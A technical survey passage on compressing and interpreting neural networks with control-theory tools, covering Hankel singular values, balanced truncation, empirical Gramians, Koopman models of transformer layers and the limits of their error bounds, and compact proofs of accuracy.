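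In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer, 2025), the cut comes after training, with no retraining. To prepare for it, the researchers add the sum of all Hankel singular values to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes most of the values towards zero. After removing 80% of the states, they measured these accuracies:

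| Task | With the added term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.90% | 11.05% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 81.37% | 21.14% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 86.97% | 51.32% |
| Whether a path joins two points | 50.50% | 50.35% |

On the path task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the added term changed the singular values little and did not restore accuracy. In every row, the small network is a true truncation of the trained one, so the classical bound applies to each layer.

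The method does not help with a network already trained without the added term. If the Hankel singular values of one of its layers decay slowly, no small linear substitute for that layer can be accurate for all inputs, because the minimum error $\sigma_{r+1}$ remains large when $r$ is small.

### Why bounds on layers do not add up to a bound on the network

The classical bound compares a layer with its truncated version on the same input. In a network, only the first truncated layer receives its original input. Every later layer receives a changed input, and the functions in between may enlarge the change.

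For one simple design, Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, do bound the effect on the whole network. Their layers consist of a linear system with diagonal $A$, followed by a nonlinear function. The argument works if this function maps zero to zero and never increases the distance between two signals. Write $\|G^{(k)}\|$ for the $\mathcal H_\infty$ norm, or largest gain, of layer $k$, and $\|G_i^{(\ell)}\|$ for the gain of state $i$ in layer $\ell$ alone. Removing that state changes the final output by at most

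$$\|G_i^{(\ell)}\|\ \prod_{k\ne\ell}\|G^{(k)}\|\ \|u\| .$$

The layers before $\ell$ can amplify the input by at most the product of their gains, the removed state contributes at most its own gain, and the layers after $\ell$ can amplify the resulting difference by at most the product of theirs. If many layers have gains above 1, multiplying all these gains together soon gives a bound too large to be useful.

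Other designs have no largest gain. H3 and Hyena multiply the output of the convolution by a signal computed from the same input, and the convolution itself acts on a product of two other such signals. Doubling the input to such a block multiplies its output by eight. The ratio of output to input can therefore grow without limit, so a bound has to restrict how large the inputs may be.

The gain of a single state can be computed from the weights as $\|C_i\|\|B_i\|/(1-|\lambda_i|)$, where $B_i$ and $C_i$ are that state's row of $B$ and column of $C$. Gwak and colleagues rank states by this gain, relative to the other states in the layer, and could remove a third of them with an average accuracy loss of 0.52%. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) ranks states by the total energy of their response to a single pulse, on the grounds that this reflects typical inputs better than the peak gain does.

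The two rankings can disagree sharply. A slow state with $|CB| = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ has a peak gain of 100 and a pulse energy, $|CB|^2/(1-\lambda^2)$, of about 50. A fast state with $|CB| = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ has a peak gain of about 11 and a pulse energy of about 101. The fast state contributes more to the output on random noise, but the slow state contributes nine times as much on a long constant input. If long constant inputs are rare, choosing states by pulse energy will drop the state that contributes most when they occur.

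### Linearising a network at one input

An ordinary feedforward network has no recurrence, but close to any particular input it behaves almost linearly. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses this to define Gramians for it. Let $h$ be the list of all hidden activations. A small change $\delta x$ in the input then gives

$$\delta h \approx B\,\delta x, \qquad \delta y \approx C\,\delta h ,$$

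where $B$ and $C$ are Jacobians, matrices of partial derivatives, at that input. Setting $A = 0$ in the discrete Lyapunov equations gives the Gramians $BB^\top$ and $C^\top C$.

Moon's smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. The paper calls the activation function SwiGLU, and its figures match $z/(1+e^{-z})$. At the input 0.5,

$$B \approx (0.740,\ -0.238,\ 0.464,\ 0.073)^\top, \qquad C \approx (0,\ 0,\ 0.689,\ -0.438) .$$

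$C$ has zeros because the first layer affects the output only through the second. The product $BB^\top C^\top C$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, whose square root is 0.288. The matching eigenvector is $B$ scaled to length 1. Moon scores each neuron by squaring its entry in this vector and multiplying by 0.288.

With one input and one output, these scores rank neurons only by how strongly the input moves them. Multiplying $B$ by $BB^\top C^\top C$ gives $(CB)^2B$, so the singular value is $|CB|$, the slope of the output with respect to the input. The neurons' effect on the output enters the scores only as a factor that all four share. In the first layer, neuron 1 scores about ten times as high as neuron 2, but its contribution to the slope, traced through the second layer to the output, is little more than twice as large (0.20 compared with 0.09).

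The ranking also depends on where one takes the derivatives. With the same weights, the scores divide among the neurons as follows:

| | At input 0.5 | At input −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 1 | 66% | 2% |
| Layer 1, neuron 2 | 7% | 63% |
| Layer 2, neuron 1 | 26% | 0.3% |
| Layer 2, neuron 2 | 0.6% | 34% |
| Slope of the output | 0.288 | 0.087 |

At $-2$, neuron 1 of the first layer is on a nearly flat part of its activation function, so it hardly responds to small changes. An analyst who kept only the two neurons that score highest at 0.5 would discard the two that matter most at $-2$.

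One can still prove an error bound for the linear model. Its Hankel singular values are the singular values of $CB$, and a balanced truncation to $r$ directions changes its response by at most $\sigma_{r+1}\|\delta x\|$. Extending this bound to the network itself, even over a small region, would also require a limit on how fast the Jacobians change with the input, which Moon does not provide.

### Averaging over a dataset

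Averaging over many inputs avoids dependence on a single one. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, treat the layers of an image classifier as steps in time and estimate two matrices for each layer:

$$G_c = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top, \qquad G_o = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top J_i .$$

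Here $h_i$ is the layer's activation on image $i$, $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the classifier's outputs with respect to that activation. Otto and colleagues balanced much the same pair of matrices for simulated fluids. Hamadouche and Hussain compare three tests:

- Test A uses the eigenvalues of $G_c$, which measure how much the data excite each direction. This is PCA.
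- Test B uses the eigenvalues of $G_o$, which measure how much each direction affects the outputs.
- Test C uses the eigenvalues of $G_c^{1/2}G_oG_c^{1/2}$, which are the squares of empirical Hankel singular values.

Each test keeps the fewest directions whose eigenvalues add up to 99.99% of the total. The researchers then ran the original network with every layer's activations projected onto the kept directions. They also trained a narrower network from scratch, giving each layer as many neurons as the number of directions Test C kept in that layer. The table gives the total size of the hidden layers and the accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10.

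| | MNIST size | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
| Projected, Test A | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| Projected, Test B | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
| Projected, Test C | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |
| New network, Test C sizes | 277 | 95.45% | 1,339 | 54.44% |

The data excite almost every direction, so PCA can remove few of them. Choosing directions by both excitation and effect removes more than 70% of them with a small loss of accuracy.

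The last row is evidence of redundancy, since a much smaller network can do these tasks about as well. But the new network has its own weights, so we can learn very little from it about how the original network does them. Two classifiers with accuracies of 54.45% and 54.44% could in principle disagree on 91% of the images, if the images they got right overlapped as little as possible.

The projected network is the better candidate for an explanation because it runs the original weights. But its cross-entropy on MNIST rose from 0.199 to 0.254. Cross-entropy penalises low probability on the correct class, so the network's output probabilities shifted more than one would expect from the accuracy.

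An exact guarantee is possible in the last hidden layer, because the outputs are a fixed matrix $W$ times that layer's activation, plus a constant. Test B keeps ten directions there, one for each class. They span the rows of $W$, so projecting the activation onto them leaves the outputs unchanged for every possible input. Test C also keeps ten directions, but Hamadouche and Hussain make them perpendicular and use the same set to compress and reconstruct the activation, which generally changes the outputs. True balanced truncation uses one set to compress and another to reconstruct, and with ten directions it would also be exact in this layer.

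Hamadouche and Hussain state that they have no worst-case bound for the whole network. Their 99.99% threshold does not provide one, because it limits the sum of the squared Hankel singular values that are discarded, while the classical bound is twice the sum of the values themselves. In the first MNIST layer, Test C drops 142 of 256 directions. If the discarded 0.01% is spread evenly over them, the classical formula gives $2\sqrt{142\times0.0001}$, or 24%, of the square root of the sum of all the squared values. Even a linear system could therefore have a sizeable error bound at this threshold.

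A more basic problem is that $G_c$ and $G_o$ can miss rare behaviour, because they are averages over a sample, whereas the Gramians of a linear system account for every input it could receive. A sample of 2,000 images, the number used for $G_c$ on MNIST, has a 0.2% chance of containing a trigger that appears in one in a million inputs. If the sample misses the trigger, a direction that only the trigger activates has zero variance and a Hankel singular value of zero, however strongly it would affect the output. Tests A and C would drop the direction, and Test B would keep it only if the outputs were sensitive to it on ordinary inputs.

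### Empirical Gramians in a language model

Mamba-2, a family of language models built on recurrences, shows the strengths and limits of this approach on a larger scale. Its recurrences are linear in the state, but the model computes new matrices from each token. *GHOST* (2026) explains that Lyapunov equations therefore cannot give the Gramians, which have to be estimated from data. It estimates them separately for each coordinate of the state.

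Shang, Cao and Han (2026) estimate full matrices in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*. At each token, the model writes to the state along a vector $B_t$ and reads from it along a vector $C_t$. They average $B_tB_t^\top$ and $C_tC_t^\top$ over 4,096 tokens of text and balance the two averages. The state decays at the same rate in every direction, so changing its coordinates does not alter the model's output, and all the error comes from truncation. They do not retrain the model.

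PCA was poorly suited to the states. In a typical part of the model, one direction held about 90% of the state's energy, but it behaved like a constant offset that builds up over the text. The directions that carried information about the content had little energy.

Halving the state raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.6 for *GHOST*. The halved models kept 97% of the original's ability to recall five-digit numbers from earlier in the text. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the state, the result depended on how they divided the remaining directions among the layers. Giving each layer an equal share preserved 5% of the recall. Giving more to layers with slowly decaying Hankel singular values preserved 77%, with perplexity 7% higher than the original's. Shang and colleagues found that two ways of dividing the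 directions could differ by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. Perplexity averages over all tokens, few of which depend on recalling a number.

### Choosing a method

For a layer with a fixed linear recurrence, exact Gramians are the obvious choice because they take little compute, require no data, and give a proved worst-case bound for that layer. If the Hankel singular values decay too slowly for useful truncation, the remaining option is to train a different network that is easier to truncate. Any explanation will then describe the new network.

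For a transformer or an ordinary classifier, one can use either Jacobians at one input or averages over a dataset. Jacobians help answer questions about a single prediction, such as which neurons would change this output if the input moved slightly. Averages help answer questions about typical behaviour, but they require more computation because they need derivatives of every output on many inputs. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, so in practice one would have to sample or combine them.

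Neither gives a bound on the network's error, so the analyst should treat the selected directions as a proposal. The analyst can then run the original network with only those directions kept, and bound or estimate the difference from the unmodified network by other means. Alternatively, the analyst can follow Dhor and Chen and truncate a linear system fitted to the transformer's activations, but the classical bound then covers only the fitted system.

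## A truncation bound for transformers and what it covers

Dhor and Chen prove an error bound for truncating the linear system they fit to a transformer's activations. The bound closely resembles the Enns–Glover bound but takes into account which inputs are common.

### Layers as steps in time

Pick one token position in a prompt and follow its residual stream through the layers. Let $h_\ell$ be the stream after layer $\ell$, $u_\ell$ the vector that the next layer's attention heads add to it, and $m$ the next layer's MLP together with its rescaling step. Then

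$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell + m(h_\ell + u_\ell) .$$

This has the form of a dynamical system. The layer number takes the place of time, the residual stream is the state, and the attention output is the input. Other tokens can influence this position only through attention, so it is natural to treat the attention output as an external input. The MLP makes the system nonlinear.

There is some reason to hope that a linear system could approximate it. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026), which also fits linear maps from layer to layer, cites earlier findings that a linear map relates the activations of adjacent layers almost perfectly.

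### From a nonlinear system to a linear one

Dhor and Chen use the Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman introduced in the 1930s. Instead of following the state $x$ itself, one follows functions of the state, called observables. If the system moves from $x$ to $F(x)$, the operator $\mathcal K$ turns an observable $\psi$ into

$$(\mathcal K\psi)(x) = \psi(F(x)) .$$

The operator is linear even when $F$ is not, because evaluating the sum of two observables at the next state gives the sum of their values there. However, a full description usually needs infinitely many observables.

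Sometimes a few are enough. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, give the example

$$x_1^+ = x_1 + x_2^2 + u, \qquad x_2^+ = 0.9\,x_2 ,$$

where the plus sign marks the next value. The square makes this system nonlinear. But $x_2^2$ itself becomes $0.81\,x_2^2$ at the next step, so with $x_2^2$ as a third coordinate the system is exactly linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_2^2\end{pmatrix}^{+} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0.9&0\\0&0&0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_2^2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}u .$$

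For a transformer, Dhor and Chen look for a list of $N$ observables, $\Psi = (\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N)$, and matrices that satisfy

$$\Psi(h_{\ell+1}) = A\,\Psi(h_\ell) + B\,u_\ell, \qquad y_\ell = C\,\Psi(h_\ell) .$$

The paper calls $A$ and $B$ the Koopman realisation of the transformer. The output $y_\ell$ is whatever the analyst wants to track, such as the score of a particular next word.

To find the matrices, they run a model on Wikipedia articles and record $h_\ell$, $u_\ell$ and $h_{\ell+1}$ at many token positions. Their main list of observables combines the leading principal directions of the activations with random Fourier features, which are waves along random directions. They rescale the observables so that all have similar variance. Least squares then gives the $A$ and $B$ that best predict the observables at the next layer:

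$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_{i}\big\|\Psi(h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}) - A\Psi(h_\ell^{(i)}) - Bu_\ell^{(i)}\big\|^2 .$$

Dhor and Chen fitted three open language models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Qwen3-8B-Base (36 layers). Most of the fits use 32 observables. Attention outputs in Qwen3-8B-Base have 4,096 entries, and using all of them would have left about 1.5 samples per fitted number, so they kept only the 64 principal directions in which the outputs vary most.

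### The weighted bound

Engineers had combined the two ideas before. *A Koopman Operator Approach for Computing and Balancing Gramians* (2017) balanced and truncated a Koopman system and applied the classical error bound to it. Dhor and Chen add weights for the inputs that a transformer's attention layers produce.

Let $W = \mathbb E[uu^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the attention outputs, which is their covariance when they have mean zero. The weighted controllability Gramian $P_W$ solves

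$$AP_WA^\top - P_W + BWB^\top = 0 ,$$

and the observability Gramian $Q$ is the same as before. The weighted Hankel singular values are $\tau_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(P_WQ)}$, in decreasing order. If $A$ is stable and both Gramians are positive definite, truncating the system to $r$ states gives

$$\big\|(G-G_r)\,W^{1/2}\big\|_{\mathcal H_\infty} \le 2\,(\tau_{r+1}+\dots+\tau_N) ,$$

where $G$ and $G_r$ are the transfer functions of the fitted and truncated systems.

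The proof is a change of units. Write each input as $u = W^{1/2}v$, so that $v$ has the same strength in every direction on average. The system driven by $v$ has input matrix $BW^{1/2}$ and controllability Gramian $P_W$, and the Enns–Glover bound applies to it directly. In terms of the original input, the result is

$$\|y-y_r\| \le 2\,(\tau_{r+1}+\dots+\tau_N)\,\big\|W^{-1/2}u\big\| .$$

This form holds for every input sequence, but it measures the size of an input relative to what is typical in its direction.

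The weighted values satisfy $\tau_i \le \sqrt{w_{\max}}\,\sigma_i$ for every $i$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W$. This holds because $W$ is at most $w_{\max}$ times the identity matrix, so the weighted Gramian is at most $w_{\max}$ times the classical one. So the weighted bound is at worst equal to the classical bound for inputs that are as strong in every direction as they are in the strongest one.

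### How much tighter the weighting makes it

The gain depends on how unevenly the inputs are spread over the $p$ available directions. Dhor and Chen measure this by the effective rank, $r_{\text{eff}} = \mathrm{tr}(W)/w_{\max}$, which equals 1 if all inputs lie along one line and $p$ if they are equally strong in every direction. They found an effective rank of 10.8, out of a possible 4,096, for attention outputs at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low values of the same kind of ratio, which it calls stable rank, for the queries, keys and values in the attention layers of Llama 70B.

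Inputs with an effective rank of 10.8 can still use more than 11 directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, based on the entropy of the singular values, and finds that attention outputs fill about 60% of the available dimensions in several model families, including Qwen 3. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of what a middle layer's attention output contributes to predicting text required keeping 39.1% of the dimensions, or about 1,600.

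The two measures can give very different numbers for the same data. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and each of the other 4,095 has variance 0.0024. The effective rank as Dhor and Chen define it is 10.8, but the entropy measure gives about 4,050. The strongest direction holds only 9% of the variance, so an explanation that kept only that direction would leave out most of what attention writes.

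Dhor and Chen use the effective rank to derive a corollary for inputs whose variances fall off as a power law. Under it, the weighted bound is roughly $\sqrt{r_{\text{eff}}/p}$ times the scaled classical one. With $r_{\text{eff}} = 10.8$ and $p = 4{,}096$, this factor is 0.05, which would make the bound about 20 times tighter.

That factor is correct for a state that responds equally to all $p$ directions, because the average variance it receives is $\mathrm{tr}(W)/p$ instead of $w_{\max}$. But the corollary does not assume an equal response. Its proof relies on a "generic" $A$, which is not among the stated conditions, and the outcome also depends on $B$. The factor can fail when the system does not respond to some input directions. Adding such directions leaves both sets of Hankel singular values unchanged, so the true ratio between the two bounds stays the same, but $p$ grows and the claimed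 factor shrinks towards zero. The weighting also does not tighten the bound for a system that responds only to the strongest input direction.

The factor of 0.05 also does not apply to the systems that Dhor and Chen fitted, which have 64 inputs. With the same effective rank and an equal response to all 64 inputs, the factor would be $\sqrt{10.8/64}$, or 0.41.

The theorem also states that the weighted values are strictly smaller for at least $N - r_{\text{eff}}$ of the $N$ states, provided that some input weaker than the strongest has an effect. This claim needs a stronger condition too. For example, a system could have ten states with separate outputs, nine driven only by an input of variance 1 and the tenth only by an input of variance 0.1. The effective rank is then 1.1, so at least nine values should fall. But if the tenth state has by far the largest Hankel singular value, only that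 value falls. Truncation would remove some of the other nine states, and for them the weighted and classical bounds are identical.

The claim is true if $B$ has full row rank, which means the inputs can push the lifted state in any direction within one step. A fit with 32 observables and 64 inputs can meet this condition, but one with 128 observables and 64 inputs cannot.

These gaps affect only how much the weighting helps, since the bound itself follows from Enns–Glover. Computing both sums of discarded values for a real model would directly show how much it helps, but Dhor and Chen do not do this for any of their three models. They measured the effective rank but not the truncation bound, so their work doesn't show whether ten or twenty states would give a useful bound.

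### What happens to a rare input

Suppose that one state of a fitted system has no connection to the others and follows

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + u_k, \qquad y_k = x_k .$$

Both of its Gramians are $1/(1-0.25) = 4/3$, so its Hankel singular value is $4/3$, and dropping the state adds about 2.67 to the classical bound. If the input is 10 once in a million steps and 0 otherwise, its second moment is $100/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.0001$. The weighted Hankel singular value is then $\sqrt{0.0001}\times 4/3$, or 0.0133, and dropping the state adds about 0.027 to the weighted bound.

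When the input does occur, the state outputs 10 at the next step, then 5, then 2.5, all of which the truncated system leaves out.

The weighted bound still holds here, because it must be multiplied by the input's size in the weighted units. An input of 10 has size $10/\sqrt{0.0001} = 1{,}000$ in those units, so the bound allows an error of about 26.7, the same as the classical bound's $2.67 \times 10$. The actual error over all steps is $\sqrt{100/0.75}$, or about 11.5. The weighting doesn't tighten the bound for this input, because it makes the Hankel singular value 100 times smaller but the input 100 times larger.

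An analyst who looks only at the weighted values would conclude that the state is negligible, and on average it is. If such inputs arrive independently at each step, the root-mean-square error is 0.0115, well within 0.027. Dhor and Chen describe the weighted norm as a limit on the worst-case output error for inputs drawn from a process with the measured covariance. But the worst output error in this example is 10, so with a single output, 0.027 limits the root-mean-square error, not the largest error.

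Like Hamadouche and Hussain's averages, the estimate of $W$ would probably miss the rare input. The largest sample for Qwen3-8B-Base had 106,660 entries, which gives about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. Choosing the 64 strongest directions before fitting may also leave $B$ without a direction that attention rarely uses.

An analyst who wants the weighted bound to cover rare inputs could compute $\|W^{-1/2}u\|$ for each new prompt and flag the prompts where this norm is unusually large. This would require running the original model to get $u$ and estimating $W$ reliably in its weakest directions.

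### The distance between the fitted system and the transformer

A bound for the transformer has to include the error of the fit. Write the part of each step that the linear system fails to predict as

$$e_\ell = \Psi(h_{\ell+1}) - A\Psi(h_\ell) - Bu_\ell .$$

If the linear system starts from the correct observables and runs for $L$ layers, its output differs from the transformer's value of $C\Psi$ by

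$$C\big(e_{L-1} + Ae_{L-2} + \dots + A^{L-1}e_0\big) .$$

Truncation adds its own error to this. The theorem limits the truncation error and says nothing about the sum above.

Dhor and Chen measured the size of the one-step errors. The table also lists several other measurements relevant to whether the theorem applies.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step fitting error, relative to the size of the observables | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
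| Error on new data, a separate fit for each layer | 0.263 | 0.326 | 0.244 |
| Error on new data, one fit for all layers | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.291 |
| Largest growing eigenvalue, with the stream's log-length as an extra observable | 1.137 | 1.107 | 1.291 |
| Measured growth of the stream's length per layer | 1.111 | 1.077 | 1.326 |
| Strongest correlation between observables and attention output | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

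At the middle layers, the linear system misses between 15% and 30% of the next layer's observables, measured as a root-mean-square over the sample. This error would remain even if the truncation error were zero. The figures are averages, so the error on an unusual prompt may be much larger.

Control engineers who work with Koopman models face the same problem and usually include the mismatch as an explicit term. *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2026) adds a disturbance to the lifted equation at every step and assumes a maximum size for it. That size comes from data, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that no larger mismatch will occur. A bound for a transformer would need a proved limit on $e_\ell$ over all the prompts it is supposed to cover.

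The fitting error can also distort the Gramians' ranking of directions. To assess how well a system's outputs distinguish two starting states, *Learning Control-Relevant Koopman Representations from Input-Output Trajectories* (2026) takes the margin given by the fitted observability Gramian and subtracts an allowance for the residual. If the allowance is as large as the margin, the Gramian does not guarantee that the real system's outputs differ at all. Dhor and Chen's theorem uses the fitted Gramians without this allowance.

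### Why more observables cannot remove the error

In the example from Mezić and colleagues, adding one observable made the system exactly linear. That worked because the input never reaches $x_2$, the variable that is squared. In a transformer, attention can add to the residual stream in many directions, and the MLP then acts on the sum.

Suppose one observable is the component of the stream along some direction $w$. An exact linear system would require

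$$w^\top\big(s + m(s)\big) = a^\top\Psi(h) + b^\top u, \qquad s = h + u ,$$

for fixed vectors $a$ and $b$. Now hold $h$ fixed and vary $u$. The right-hand side changes linearly, so the left-hand side must do so too. The MLP's output along $w$ would then have to be a linear function of $s$ plus a constant, at least over the range that attention can reach. Real MLPs are nonlinear, so the fit cannot be exact.

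Nonlinear observables cause problems even without an MLP. If a layer only adds the input, so that $x^+ = x + u$, the observable $x^2$ becomes $x^2 + 2xu + u^2$. The term $2xu$ multiplies the state by the input, and $A\Psi(x) + Bu$ cannot represent that product.

Heeg and Worthmann (2026), in *Limitations of LTI Koopman Modeling for Nonlinear Control Systems*, prove a general result of this kind for continuous time. They assume that the observables include the state's coordinates and that inputs can influence the state in every direction, directly or through the dynamics. Under these assumptions, an exact linear system exists only if the original system is already linear, up to a constant. Their analysis also indicates that adding observables cannot make the error arbitrarily small. Dhor and Chen recognise that more data does not eliminate the error from an imperfect list of observables, and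 they recommend a richer list, but Heeg and Worthmann's result limits how much a richer list can reduce the error.

A bilinear model would have a place for $2xu$, but the better fit would come at the expense of the Enns–Glover bound.

Two of the theorem's assumptions also conflict. The first is that the observables are exactly closed under the layer map for every input. Mezić and colleagues show that an exact linear system with inputs then brings the constant function into the set of observables. A constant stays the same from layer to layer, so $A$ has an eigenvalue of 1, but the theorem also assumes that every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. Setting the constant aside resolves the conflict. So does dropping the assumption of exact closure, since the bound needs only the three matrices, but the bound then applies to whatever linear system those matrices define.

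### Stability, layers and starting states

The length of the residual stream grows with depth. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of that length as an observable, each fitted system gained an eigenvalue above 1, close to the measured growth rate. They take this as evidence that the fit captures real dynamics. But an eigenvalue above 1 also makes the system unstable, which is a problem for the truncation bound.

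They propose to replace $A$ by $\gamma A$, with $\gamma$ small enough to restore stability, "at the cost of a $\gamma$-dependent factor". For the Qwen system, $\gamma$ has to be below $1/1.291$, or 0.775. This damping reduces a signal to about 1% of its original strength after 18 layers, which can make information that travels far through the network look unimportant.

The factor comes from a rescaling. Multiplying the state, input and output at layer $k$ by $\gamma^k$ turns the original system into a damped one, and undoing this after $L$ layers can multiply the error by $\gamma^{-L}$. If the same matrix applied throughout the network, the factor would be nearly 10,000 for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and about 5 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. A bound for a limited number of steps, like the one Redmann and Kürschner proved for continuous time, would suit a transformer better, because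 no signal passes through more layers than the network has.

Dhor and Chen fitted a separate $A$ for each layer they analysed and found that the matrices for adjacent layers differ by more than sampling error can explain. Balanced truncation, however, assumes that $A$ never changes, so a system fitted at layer 18 describes an imaginary network that repeats layer 18 indefinitely. One can fit a single $A$ to all layers, but it predicts new data less well, as the table shows.

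The Enns–Glover bound also requires the starting state to be zero, but the residual stream at each position starts with a representation of the token there. If the analysis begins at a middle layer, the starting state contains everything the earlier layers have computed. Schröder and Voigt's extra term for a nonzero starting state could cover both cases.

### Attention as an outside input

The attention output is not really external, because the model computes it from the residual streams of the prompt's tokens, including the one under study. In all three models, some combination of the observables correlates at 0.82 or more with some combination of the attention outputs. But the observables explain only 8% to 22% of the attention outputs' total variance, so the dependence is concentrated in a few directions.

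When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that the observables predict and refitted the system, its eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the sampling error. Fitting the system with or without that part is reasonable, but the two procedures give different Hankel singular values. Dhor and Chen report both and leave the choice open.

The bound compares the two linear systems on the same sequence of attention outputs, and the only way to get that sequence for a new prompt is to run the original transformer. The truncated system therefore cannot serve as a simplified model of how the transformer turns a prompt into an answer. It covers what happens at one position after attention has moved information there, but not how the heads determine which information to move.

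If an analyst put the truncated states back into the transformer, the outputs of later attention layers would no longer match the recorded ones. A bound would then also have to account for how the error passes through attention.

### Identifiable directions and readable directions

Dhor and Chen mainly want to find an internal structure that does not depend on how the analyst looks for it. The eigenvalues of $A$ are a good candidate because they are the same in every coordinate system for the observables. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the error in estimating the eigenvalues from $M$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$.

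To test this, they fitted the system to two separate halves of the data and compared the eigenvalues. On Qwen3-8B-Base the largest difference shrank as $M^{-0.506}$, close to the prediction, so four times as much data halved it. On GPT-2 Small the exponent was $-0.286$, and four times as much data reduced the difference by only a third.

The eigenvalues still depend on the choice of observables, which Dhor and Chen fit separately for each model. They compared copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. The eigenvalues differed by at least 4.6 times the sampling error in all nine comparisons. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that their test for whether two models have the same structure therefore fails in its original form.

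Each eigenvalue comes with an eigenvector, or Koopman mode, a pattern that grows or shrinks by a fixed factor from one layer to the next. Dhor and Chen prove that these modes cannot, in general, coincide with the principal directions that analysts already inspect. Principal directions are always perpendicular to one another. If $A$ has distinct eigenvalues and its eigenvectors are also the principal directions, then its eigenvectors are perpendicular too, which makes $A$ a normal matrix. So if $A$ is not normal, at least one principal direction differs from every mode.

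The theorem concerns the linear system driven by white noise, and by itself it does not show that the difference is large. An example shows that it can be:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 100\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrix has eigenvectors $(1, 0)$ and $(100, -0.4)$, which point in almost the same direction. With equal noise in both coordinates, the weaker principal direction is 89.7 degrees from the nearer eigenvector. The condition number of the eigenvector matrix is about 500, compared with 1 for a normal matrix. Dhor and Chen measured condition numbers of 78.7 for GPT-2 Small, 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

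They then tested whether the modes help to explain indirect object identification (IOI). They removed directions from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small on 4,096 prompts and measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The logit difference was 3.23 before any removal.

| Directions removed | Reduction with 8 | Reduction with 32 |
|---|---|---|
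| Principal directions | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The modes capture something relevant to the task, but less than principal directions do. They did not correspond to the attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task. The list of eigenvalues is reproducible, but the short list of modes that an analyst would present as the explanation changes with the sample. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most influential modes from different samples, the subspaces had a median agreement of only 0.290, where identical subspaces would score 1.

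To examine a mode in the residual stream, Dhor and Chen had to translate it back from the observables with another linear fit. That fit had a median relative error of 0.231, which may account for some of the modes' weakness. The test also does not evaluate the truncated system in the theorem, because modes depend only on $A$, whereas balanced truncation also uses $B$ and $C$ to choose directions. Dhor and Chen did not test balanced directions, which might do better or worse on this task.

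In a separate test, Dhor and Chen used a few directions at the current layer to predict the residual stream at later layers. They scored each choice of directions on a scale where 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is a random one. The modes never scored better than principal directions, but the gap narrowed from 0.48 for the next layer to 0.12 nine layers ahead.

Dhor and Chen found a similar trade-off when they trained sparse autoencoders with an added penalty for features whose next-layer values the fitted system predicts poorly. The eigenvalues became 41% more consistent between samples. But reconstruction became slightly worse, and autoencoders trained from different random starting weights agreed less on their features, with average similarity falling from 0.526 to 0.428.

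Dhor and Chen describe the eigenvalues as a fingerprint of the model. They explicitly do not claim that the eigenvalues make the model's computation readable, or that they establish coverage of its behaviour or robustness to unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. In their view, a safety argument that needs both a reproducible property and a readable explanation would have to use a separate tool for each.

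## Proving a bound with a calculation shorter than testing every input

Dhor and Chen's bound applies to a linear system fitted to a transformer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about a small transformer itself, using its actual weights. They use an explanation of how the transformer works to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The calculation can take millions of times fewer operations than testing every input.

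### Turning an explanation into a calculation

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network $M$ of the given design,

$$C(M) \le \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[M(x)\text{ is correct}\big].$$

Running the program on one network's weights then gives a proved lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the program's computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by the ratio of the bound to the true accuracy.

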